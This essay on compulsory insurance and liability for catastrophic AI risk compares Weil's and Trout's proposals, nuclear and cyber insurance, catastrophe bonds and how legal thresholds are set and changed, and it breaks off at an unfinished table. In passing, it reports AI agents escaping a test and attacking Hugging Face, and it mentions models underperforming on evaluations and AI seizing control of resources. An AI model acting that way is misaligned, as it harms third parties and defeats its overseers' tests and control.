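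Cloud providers could help enforce the requirement. The law could forbid them to rent large clusters to customers who don't show proof of insurance. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations over 90 days needs about 64,000 of the chips in the earlier example, which a provider could hardly overlook. But a startup might buy its own chips or rent them abroad. Some providers also develop AI or invest in companies that do, and could use the rule as an excuse to delay a competitor. The law should therefore require providers to accept any valid policy and give them no power to judge the research themselves.

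Another possibility is to make investors share the liability, since they would share the profits. As a precedent, shareholders in many American banks until the 1930s could owe a further sum, up to the face value of their shares, if the bank failed. A milder version would require a startup to set aside a tenth of each funding round to compensate future victims. The startup in the example would have $300 million in reserve, which it could not spend even as its other money ran out.

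The reserve would pay for small accidents but would not prevent the gamble described above. Counting its $60 million in other assets, the startup would expect to lose 2% of $360 million, or $7.2 million, against an expected gain of $500 million. Making investors liable for another $3 billion would add $60 million to the expected loss. Neither measure could replace a large insurance policy, and investor liability might discourage investment in harmless AI companies too. Investors have an advantage over an outside insurer, though, because they often sit on the board and can question a risky experiment before it begins.

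### University research

Universities need separate treatment because they seldom have the money for large premiums and much of their work uses little computing power. A laboratory that ran 64 of the chips above for a year would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the American threshold for a frontier model. Exempting academic projects below 10^24 operations a year would free such a laboratory from the insurance requirement.

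An exemption for every university, like the one in the ARCH Act, would be easier to abuse. A startup could fund a professor's laboratory, have the risky experiments done there and keep the commercial rights. The exemption could instead depend on the project, and end when a company had the right to profit from the results or when the researchers gave an agent access to systems outside the laboratory. Academics would then have to check the terms of their grants, but most could continue without buying insurance.

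## How liability rules and insurers would sort the risks

A coverage test either requires research to be insured or doesn't, but insurers can make finer distinctions by raising the premium a little for each extra risk. Lawmakers could therefore write a broad definition and leave most of the sorting to insurers, if insurers can tell one developer's risk from another's.

### Pricing by degree

The pure premium is the part of the price that pays for expected losses:

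pure premium = yearly chance of a loss × size of the loss.

An insurer sets the premium by taking the expected annual loss and adding something for expenses, profit and uncertainty. For a developer with a 0.1% chance per year of causing a $10 billion loss, the expected annual loss is 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million. But nobody knows the true probability, and an estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low.

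| Yearly chance of a $10 billion loss | Pure premium | Chance that five such developers have no loss in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 million | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | $10 million | 95% |
| 1% | $100 million | 61% |

The last column shows that a decade without a disaster would be unsurprising even if the highest estimate were right, so insurers would learn little from experience.

Even a rough insurance premium is harder to avoid than a fixed legal threshold. If the premium rose in proportion to compute, using 5% less compute in a training run would reduce the premium by only about 5%.

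Insurers can also charge more when they are unsure of the risk. Weil (2026) compares this surcharge to a tax on opacity in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, because a developer could reduce it by letting the insurer see more. The surcharge could be very large. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover would cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05% to 0.5%. At 6%, a $10 billion policy would cost $600 million a year, or 60 times the pure premium in the middle row. Trout also doubts that insurers would willingly sell much more than $500 million of this cover to one developer.

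### A broad duty with cheap cover

A mistake in the legal definition would matter less if the law required every AI project to carry insurance and insurers sold a cheap standard policy for projects that looked harmless. The developer of a spam filter would then have to buy insurance, but would pay very little.

The insurer would still need a way to recognise the harmless projects. In the earlier example, 10 of the 10,000 projects are dangerous, and each of those has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. If the insurer's questionnaire flags nine of the dangerous projects and 1% of the safe ones, the other 9,891 projects get the standard policy. The one dangerous project among them has an expected loss of $100 million, which adds about $10,000 to each standard premium.

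The insurer could avoid this by limiting the standard policy to $10 million. The missed project would then add only about $10 to each premium, but the policy would cover at most a thousandth of its victims' losses. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to specify which projects need a higher limit, which means writing a coverage test again.

### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil proposes combining strict liability, punitive damages for near-catastrophes and compulsory insurance. Under current US law, a person harmed by an AI system would generally have to prove that the developer was careless and name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, points out that not building the system does not count as such a precaution. Courts could remove the need to prove carelessness by treating the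 training and deployment of unpredictable AI as an "abnormally dangerous activity". This existing doctrine imposes strict liability for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care.

A judge would have to decide which activities are abnormally dangerous. If one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third sells it, strict liability would apply only to the companies whose own step met that test. The others would be liable only for negligence.

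Weil's punitive damages resemble Hanson's formula in making an owner pay more for an accident that could have been far worse. Hanson counts conditions that contributed to the harm, while Weil would estimate the risk of the catastrophe itself. In the AXRP interview, he imagines a system that does some ordinary harm but could have done far worse. The chance that it would kill a million people was 0.01%, and the chance that it would wipe out humanity was 0.0001%. At $10 million per life, a figure the interviewer mentions, the expected harm is

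(1/10,000) × 1 million × $10 million = $1 billion

from the smaller catastrophe and

(1/1,000,000) × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 billion

from extinction. Courts would spread the $81 billion over the ordinary accidents the system was likely to cause, so 100 expected accidents would mean $810 million each. They would put more of it on accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

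Almost all of this total depends on the probability of extinction, which experts disagree widely about. If the jury put that probability at one in 100 million, the total would fall to $1.8 billion. Weil replies that juries only have to be roughly right and not consistently biased, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. That is reasonable for a company that expects many cases, but a single mistaken award could ruin a startup or an insurer with one large policy.

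Courts would also need to know which disasters are uninsurable, since those are the ones punitive damages should reflect. Weil believes insurance policies currently cover at most about $10 billion, although his original paper assumed $1 trillion. He would start the threshold near $10 billion and raise it for any developer that could show it had bought more cover.

Much of this would need new legislation. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also discusses paying part of the damages into an AI safety fund.

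Only a legislature could require insurance. Weil would make the required amount rise with a system's dangerous capabilities, which developers would forecast before training and measure before deployment. This is a graduated capability test, and it has the same problems with forecasting and with models that underperform on tests.

The 2026 article is more specific about pricing. Insurers would cover a developer's whole business for a year at a time and set the premium by training compute, evaluation results and how widely people use its models. They would reassess the risk after a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights, or the discovery of capabilities beyond those already tested. Most of the candidate tests for coverage would therefore be used to set the price instead. The advantage is that an error in one test would change the premium but would not determine whether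 there is any insurance to compensate victims.

Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that the scheme has gaps. Punitive damages cannot discourage a catastrophe that gives no warning through smaller accidents, developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and government laboratories would have little reason to fear a lawsuit. Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could greatly increase the cost of insuring people against injury. If those people ultimately bear that cost, they could lose more than they gain in safety.

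### Trout's critical AI occurrences

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) starts from the opposite concern, that unlimited liability would make the risk impossible to insure. It proposes special rules for "critical AI occurrences", which are events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses". Frontier developers would be strictly liable for these events up to a cap, and would have to insure that liability. Victims could not sue anyone else.

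Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap on liability need not make developers more careless. Trout would set the cap well above what developers could afford on their own, so that requiring insurance would still increase the amount at stake. A cap much above $200 billion would probably discourage development without making anyone more careful. If only one party is liable, insurers also do not have to reserve money for the same accident under several companies' policies.

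Compulsory insurance would also correct a bias in who leads the industry. If ten equally able developers estimate the same risk and make different errors, the one that most underestimates it will tend to move fastest. With compulsory insurance, that developer would have to pay a premium now for the risk it had underestimated.

| | Weil | Trout |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Developers of advanced AI, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities | Frontier developers |
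| Which harms | Those caused by abnormally dangerous training or deployment | Critical AI occurrences |
| Amount owed | Compensation plus punitive damages | Compensation up to a cap |
| Whom victims can sue | Every company that contributed, under strict liability or negligence | The developer only |
| Hardest thing to define | The size of a risk that did not materialise | An event that "easily could have" been catastrophic |

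Trout suggests defining these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat, or whether they affect things such as critical infrastructure. The choice could determine whether the attack on Hugging Face counts. Its damage would probably fall below any threshold meant for catastrophes, but a definition based on technical failure could include it, because the agents had escaped from a test. Under Weil's rules, a court would have to estimate how likely something much worse had been, but would not have to classify the attack.

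Exclusive liability also requires identifying a single developer for each model. That is simple when a laboratory sells access to its own system, but much harder when a small company distils or retrains someone else's. The ARCH Act removes the need to pick one by making every frontier developer in the chain liable, though it does not require any of them to carry insurance.

For losses too large for private insurers, Trout (2024) proposed a separate government programme that would charge developers according to risk. The law would still need a threshold, because developers would have to join if they trained a model above a certain amount of effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as computing power.

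### The nuclear precedent

Trout's model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Electric companies had largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers had no accident record on which to base prices. The Act clarified liability, required operators to buy insurance, and provided government support for losses above their coverage. Insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act capped liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry.

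The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules set the amount of cover by the reactor's type and power.

| Reactor | Required cover |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 kilowatts of heat | $1 million |
| Over 10 and up to 100 kilowatts of heat | $1.5 million |
| Over 100 kilowatts and up to 1 megawatt of heat, except testing reactors and some others | $2.5 million |
| Most other reactors below 100 megawatts of electricity | $185 per kilowatt of heat × a population factor, with a minimum of $4.5 million and a maximum of $74 million |
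| 100 megawatts of electricity or more | The most that private insurers offer ($500 million since 2024), plus a share of larger losses |

A reactor licensed to produce 50 megawatts of heat has a base amount of $9.25 million, or $185 for each of its 50,000 kilowatts. If many people lived nearby and the population factor were 2, its owner would need $18.5 million of cover. For the largest reactors, an accident at one plant can oblige every operator to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Weil suggests a similar arrangement for frontier developers, which would give each of them a stake in its rivals' safety.

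This system works because power is easy to measure and closely related to the possible harm. The licence sets a maximum power, and engineers can calculate a reactor's heat output from the flow and temperature of its coolant. A more powerful reactor generally contains more radioactive material, and officials can count the people who live near it.

Training compute is the nearest equivalent for AI, and developers can measure it reasonably well, but it does not limit the harm in the same way. Unlike a reactor, an AI model can become much more powerful when someone finds a better algorithm, and people can download copies of it. It also has no fixed neighbourhood from which to calculate a population factor. *Catastrophic Liability* calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem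 unclear in comparison.

Even the nuclear rules need a definition of a serious accident. Operators give up certain legal defences only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which the Commission defines by the radiation released beyond the site and the resulting injuries or damage. In 1980 it decided that the accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify. Insurers still paid claims, but the decision shows that an accident can alarm a whole country without meeting the legal definition of a serious one.

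Other countries also divide nuclear losses between private and public money. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance covers at least €700 million, the national government at least another €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million more. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that copying such a scheme for AI could lead to disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident" and how much cover different incidents need.

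ANI's pricing record is still encouraging. It employs nuclear engineers who inspect each plant, and it adds a surcharge for poor results. Its ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with the industry's private safety index. According to a 1981 study that Trout cites, premiums at the time implied that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. A government study had estimated once in 20,000. With 100 reactors operating, the insurers' figure meant an accident every four years, compared with every 200 years under the government's. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

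### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance can also make customers less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. In a 2025 article, Trout examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the answer, although according to the article, the company did not pay for the research.

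Pollution insurance appears to have made companies safer against disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but studies of small, frequent pollution found that it helped only slightly or sometimes made things worse. Trout explains that customers already punish a firm whose products often harm them, while outsiders harmed by a rare disaster have no such influence. The article's examples of rare disasters include an AI model escaping during testing and committing cybercrimes. OpenAI disclosed something similar about seven months later.

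People in the industry told Trout that insurers also give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. Under a broad duty to insure with cheap cover, the policies meant to separate safe projects from dangerous ones would be small, so they would get the least scrutiny.

Trout therefore compares two designs:

- **Broad and shallow:** many developers and users buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers can exclude catastrophes, and the largest companies can insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.
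- **Narrow and deep:** only the developers at the very frontier insure, for at least about $2 billion, against specified catastrophes that the insurer cannot exclude. The law forbids pure captives and requires a financially strong insurer.

Trout expects the first design to achieve little. The second would need more cover than insurers now want to sell, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. If the developers failed to agree, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly, as they do for nuclear plants. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and, with no competitors, could inspect strictly without losing customers.

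This is the more convincing design for preventing disasters, but it depends heavily on defining the frontier correctly. A company wrongly left out would have no insurance policy and no inspector. The startup with $3 billion and no sales could be left out unless the law counted its spending as well as the models it had already trained.

### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurers had more than two decades to learn how to make their customers safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, conclude that they mostly failed, for reasons that probably apply to AI as well.

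The first was a lack of data. Companies usually had no duty to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, so insurers at first covered little besides those breaches. When insurers expanded their coverage, attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many doubled or tripled their premiums.

Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that often missed how a company had set up its security, and brokers and clients resisted anything more intrusive. Most premiums therefore depended on revenue or industry, so a customer that spent $5 million on security and halved its risk might pay the same as before.

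This is strong evidence against the idea that insurers will sort risks better than a statute. Insurers could use any information they liked, and they settled on something close to the revenue tests that lawmakers use. Even after an attack, the lawyers they supplied sometimes avoided recording which safeguards had been in place, because the records might help someone sue. This reduced their customers' liability without making attacks less likely.

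Trout replies that cyber insurers priced the risk well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. Trout attributes the later surge in claims largely to the pandemic, which few people had foreseen. Insurers tend to do reasonably well with dangers they have recognised, even if they cannot measure them exactly, and badly with ones they have not considered. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

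The two accounts are compatible, because an insurer can collect enough money overall while charging each customer the wrong amount. Trout concedes much of this but argues that crude prices still help. If premiums rise with the scale of a developer's work, the developer has a reason to do less of it, even if it gets no discount for doing it safely. Insurers can also refuse to cover anyone without a particular safeguard, as many cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication.

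That defence works better for slowing down an industry than for choosing which projects to insure. The nuclear insurers successfully sorted individual plants by risk, but they had engineers, one specialised pool and a small number of similar sites. AI insurance could resemble nuclear insurance if it covered a few laboratories, but would probably be more like cyber insurance if it covered thousands of companies.

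Schwarcz and Wolff would rather start with mandatory reporting, as California did in SB 53. They admit regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards work, but a regulator can at least require every company to supply data. Insurers would need the same data, so reporting looks like a sensible first step under either plan.

### What insurers sell in late 2026

Insurers in the ordinary market have been moving away from covering AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in August that they seemed to be preparing to exclude it. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most customers had not checked whether they were still covered (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*).

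Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, quotes Erin Kenneally, who thinks insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company sells risk evidence to underwriters, so the claim is also a sales argument. The think tank CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that the retreat will remove a useful incentive, since companies often adopt safer practices to get lower premiums.

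Many policies still do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, where this omission could lead to disputes over claims. Trout's article explains what the main kinds of policy might cover, and Weil's describes the newer specialist products.

| Policy | What it might cover |
|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions | A client's loss from wrong information, faulty code or a transaction an agent should not have made |
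| Commercial general liability | Injury or property damage caused by AI in a physical product |
| Cyber | Some security failures caused by AI, and fraud using deepfakes |
| Specialist AI policies | A model that performs worse than promised, or losses from a chatbot's errors |

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London now back policies for chatbot errors. These products cover fairly ordinary commercial losses. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, according to Trout, and they cap the payment on any single claim.

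Policies that exclude AI-related losses also have to define AI. If an employee asks a chatbot to check a bridge design, both miss the same mistake, and the bridge collapses, the insurer and the customer could disagree about whether AI caused the collapse. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects the new exclusions to lead to coverage disputes. American courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so an insurer that wants to exclude AI has a strong reason to define it broadly. If a legislature borrowed such a definition for compulsory insurance, the requirement would cover far too much.

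Little is public about frontier developers' own insurance. Anthropic warned in its share-offering documents that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company has promised some partners compensation without an upper limit. Trout expects the largest companies, such as Google and Microsoft, to use captives (insurers they own themselves) if an insurance law allows it. People harmed by these companies would then still depend on much the same assets for compensation.

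### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers will not. A catastrophe bond pays them a high return unless a specified disaster happens, in which case they lose some or all of their money. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has already used such bonds for earthquake cover. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose a version for AI. Reti runs a company that measures AI risk, so it could benefit from such a market. The bond would work as follows:

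1. A developer sets up a separate legal entity to issue the bond.
2. Investors buy it, and the entity keeps their money in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, called a coupon, which serves as its insurance premium.
4. If the specified disaster happens, the entity uses the investors' money to pay for the damage. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

Reti and Weil calculate the coupon as the expected yearly loss plus a multiple of it to reward investors for the uncertainty. With an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is

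2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the money invested.

If five laboratories each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would buy about $357 million to $500 million of cover, which is at most 5% of a $10 billion loss. Insuring the whole loss would cost them $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators required developers to take part.

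The coupon could also vary with a safety index based on outside audits, so that a safer laboratory paid less. Investors, like insurers, would have trouble judging whether the index was accurate. An AI disaster could also reduce the value of their technology shares on the same day that they lost money on the bond, a risk that earthquake bonds mostly avoid.

The bond must state exactly which event makes investors pay. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger.

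| Trigger | Advantage | What someone must define |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | It is likely to identify the responsible company correctly | Which lawsuits count |
| A measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of resources above a set amount | It pays quickly | What "control" means and how to detect it |
| Total losses from AI across the industry pass a set amount | Nobody has to prove which company was at fault | Which losses AI caused |

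One reader asked how the second trigger would treat money held in the name of a person acting on an AI's instructions. An industry-wide trigger would avoid that question but would weaken each company's reason to be careful, since a safe company's bond could pay out because of a rival's accident.

The two triggers would have led to different results in the July 2026 incident. A bond that paid when a model reached the open internet without permission could have paid in May, weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. A bond that required a court award would have paid nothing so far, because Hugging Face has not publicly sought to hold OpenAI liable. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two, so that a technical failure locks up the investors' money until a court confirms who is liable. Investors would then not lose their money to a false alarm, but victims might still wait years for payment.

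## Combining the tests and keeping them current

Each candidate test misses some dangerous projects or catches some safe ones, so most lawmakers use more than one. They can require insurance for projects that meet every condition or any one of them, or they can use a quick test to decide which projects get a thorough one. They also need a way to change the conditions as AI improves.

### How two tests combine

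In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 projects are dangerous. Suppose two tests each catch 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flag 1% of the safe ones, and their errors are independent.

| Projects that must insure | Dangerous projects covered | Safe projects covered |
|---|---|---|
| Those that meet both conditions | 8.1 | 1 |
| Those that meet the first condition | 9 | 100 |
| Those that meet either condition | 9.9 | 199 |

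Requiring both conditions covers almost no safe projects but misses about one more dangerous project than a single test does. Each step down the table, from requiring both conditions to using a single test to accepting either condition, adds 0.9 of a dangerous project and about 99 safe ones. Lawmakers should therefore accept either condition if they think the benefit of insuring a dangerous project is more than about 110 times the cost of insuring a safe one, and require both if they think it is less. The only reason to choose a single test is that it is cheaper to run.

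In practice, tests often miss the same projects. If both tests missed the same dangerous project, accepting either condition would still cover only 9 of the 10. A second test therefore helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Training compute and company spending both depend heavily on how many chips a developer uses, so both tests can miss a cheap project. Combining either one with a capability test would work better.

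American laws mostly require several conditions together, such as high compute and high revenue. The EU accepts alternative conditions, so officials can also designate a smaller model directly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules and proposals, finds that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any current US state law. It also finds that the most demanding state bills failed while more modest ones passed. Laws that require several conditions may be easier to pass partly because they cover fewer companies.

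A cheap first filter saves money. Suppose a questionnaire costs $1,000 per project, catches 99% of the dangerous projects and flags 10% of the safe ones. Sending it to all 10,000 projects costs $10 million and selects about 1,009 for a full assessment, which costs $100,000 per project and has the same error rates as the tests above. Assessing only the selected projects costs another $101 million and flags about 9 dangerous projects and 10 safe ones. Assessing all 10,000 would cost $1 billion and flag the same 9 dangerous projects, along with 100 safe ones.

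Assessors never review a project that the first filter clears. If the questionnaire caught only 60% of the dangerous projects, the assessors would find about five of them. The first filter should therefore err toward flagging too many projects, and a threshold of 10^26 operations is too high for that if many dangerous projects start from copied models.

### A presumption that the developer can rebut

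The EU's AI Act treats its compute threshold as a presumption. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The notification can include evidence that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the evidence does not persuade the Commission, the stricter duties apply.

This puts the burden of proof on the party that knows most about the model. Under an insurance law, it would be worth a developer's while to spend $500,000 preparing a safety case to avoid an $8 million premium if the case had more than about a 6% chance of succeeding. But the same would be true for the developer of a dangerous model, so officials would still have to tell good evidence from bad. Low test scores would be weak evidence, because a model can perform below its ability. Proof that the model was trained only on weather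 records would be much stronger.

A presumption does not help with models below the threshold, because their developers have no reason to report them. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026), of the think tank Third Way, points out that the Californian and New York laws have no explicit provision of this kind and calls on Congress to create a federal one.

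The Commission can also amend the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that normally takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. This is fast for legislation, but the Commission first has to decide on a better threshold.

### Thresholds that officials can change

California's SB 53 leaves it to legislators to update its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change them. A change recommended in January 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028 at the earliest, and by then cheaper training could have made the recommended threshold out of date.

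The FRONTIER Act would let an under secretary at the Commerce Department change the thresholds by regulation, but only upwards. According to the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the official must review them at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The official would have to choose levels that cover the developers who present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account more efficient algorithms and chips. More efficient training is a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the official could not do. If the official raised it to 10^27 by mistake, they might not be able to lower it again.

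King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill as flexible because it licenses independent organisations to assess developers instead of fixing technical standards in law. A forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts that the office in charge will be underpowered, which could make it hard for the office to supervise the assessors.

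The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a more adjustable system in April 2024. Its model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have created a new agency and sorted AI systems into four tiers, but it never became law.

| Tier | Initial test | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Final training run below 10^24 operations | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 operations, without meeting a higher tier's test | Register the training plan and test the system every month |
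| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or abilities at or near the frontier | Permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
| Extremely high concern | The agency would define it within 12 months | The agency would set deployment requirements within 30 months |

This bill used compute as the first filter and capability to decide which systems moved to a higher level of concern. A developer had to stop training if a medium-concern system scored 80% on any one of certain benchmarks. This would have caught a dangerous system within about a month, but it would also have caused more false alarms. If each of ten benchmarks had an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless system, about 18% of harmless systems (1 − 0.98^10) would trigger a false alarm in a given month.

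Developers of specialised tools, such as fraud detectors and weather forecasters, could use a form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the bill in 2024, thought eligibility for this form should depend mostly on a system's underlying abilities and less on its stated use. One reason, given by Jules Robins, a reader whom Mowshowitz quotes, is that a powerful model built to predict supply and demand might learn a great deal about the world in order to do it well.

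The agency had to review the thresholds for high concern by 1 September each year and fix any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz wanted it to also check whether the thresholds were still necessary. As worded, the review was mainly a way to get tighter rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act permits only looser ones. An insurance law could allow changes in either direction.

The scheme did not itself require insurance, but the agency could make it a condition of a permit, and a developer's plan for obtaining it counted in the application. Panels of three judges, chosen at random, would decide each application within 60 days. A developer that lost could go to an appeal board and then to the courts. Mowshowitz objected that this gave companies several chances to win approval, even though approving a dangerous system was a worse mistake than rejecting a safe one. If each of three bodies had an independent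 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, and one approval was enough, the system would win approval about 27% of the time.

An expiry date is another way to force an update. DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that two sections of the Great American AI Act draft, which impose duties on developers, would lapse after three years. Congress would have a deadline for reconsidering them, but the duties would end if it missed that date. An insurance law would be safer if the old requirement continued until a new one replaced it.

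### Orders about a single model

Even a quarterly update would be too slow for a model that is about to cause harm. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers that work in four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order to suspend or restrict it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
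2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

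If each side used all its time, the Secretary would decide on day 40 and have five days left to issue a final order. Courts could hear constitutional claims earlier but could not otherwise suspend a provisional order.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would reverse the sequence by requiring the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before it could block a model. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government would have to prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a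 bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use nearly the same harm thresholds, so they differ mainly in who decides and when. The FRONTIER Act could make a wrongly accused developer stop before it can contest the accusation, and Anthropic's draft could let a dangerous model keep running while the court hears the case.

Critics also objected that the draft tells the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but not how the model might harm people if the court issued no order. A judge would presumably weigh that danger anyway, since the government has to prove it, but the wording could still affect a close case.

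The draft would also be hard to update. Hashim writes that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, while many state laws would lose their force. Quartz (2026) reports that in June, Anthropic wanted state rules to survive unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal. After the leak, the company said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on containment failures and automated AI research.

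| Device | Who can change coverage | How fast | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | The Commission | Normally three to six months after it adopts a change | Parliament or the Council can block the change |
| EU designation of one model | The Commission | No fixed waiting period | The developer can go to court, or ask for a reassessment after six months |
| SB 53 review | The state legislature, after a yearly recommendation | Usually a year or more | Opponents can lobby legislators and the governor |
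| FRONTIER Act thresholds | An under secretary, upwards only | At least 180 days after publication | The public can comment on the draft rule, and affected parties can sue |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | The Commerce Secretary | Immediately | The developer, at a hearing and then in court |
| Center for AI Policy tiers | A new agency | Yearly review, with monthly tests of medium-concern systems | The applicant, before an appeal board and then in court |
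| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | When the court rules | The developer, before any order takes effect |

Most of these procedures let a developer argue that it should be left out, but give outsiders little chance to argue that a developer should be included. The EU's scientific panel is a partial exception. The Center for AI Policy's bill went further and gave legal standing to a second official, who could object when the agency's head was not cautious enough.

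An emergency halt cannot replace insurance, because few insurers would sell a policy for a model that the government had just called an imminent danger. But legislators could use the same procedure for a milder order that requires a developer to insure within a few weeks and lets it argue afterwards. Officials could reasonably issue this order on weaker evidence than a halt, because a mistake would cost much less. For the leading laboratory in the earlier table, with a $20 billion budget and a $105 million premium, a 45-day halt could waste up to about $2.5 billion, while 45 days of insurance would cost about $13 million.

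### Seven projects

The tests give very different results for the same projects. Suppose each test applies from the start of training, whether or not the developer releases its model. The compute test covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The capability test covers models that can do professional AI research. The self-improvement test covers anyone who uses an AI system to develop an advanced model, and the autonomy test covers AI systems that take many steps without approval for each one. The company test covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI.

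The seven projects are imaginary:

- **Frontier training run:** a laboratory that spends $20 billion a year trains a general model with 5 × 10^26 operations. Its engineers use coding agents but approve every change.
- **Internal automated researcher:** the same laboratory runs thousands of agents on an unreleased model that needed only 2 × 10^25 operations. They design and test its successor, and one engineer approves the final version.
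- **Self-improvement startup:** a company with no sales spends $1.2 billion a year on a system that redesigns itself. Its largest training run took 8 × 10^25 operations.
- **Distilled model:** ten people use a leading model's answers to train a student with 10^24 operations. They sell it as a chatbot, and it is unusually good at finding flaws in software.
- **Hobbyist's agent:** someone fine-tunes an open-weight model, which took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and lets it run overnight with an email account and rented servers.
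- **Academic paper:** a university team lets a small model rewrite its own tools and instructions to solve programming puzzles on an isolated computer.
- **Tuning tool:** a program tries thousands of database settings and keeps the fastest.

| Project | Compute | Capability | Self-improvement | Autonomy | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
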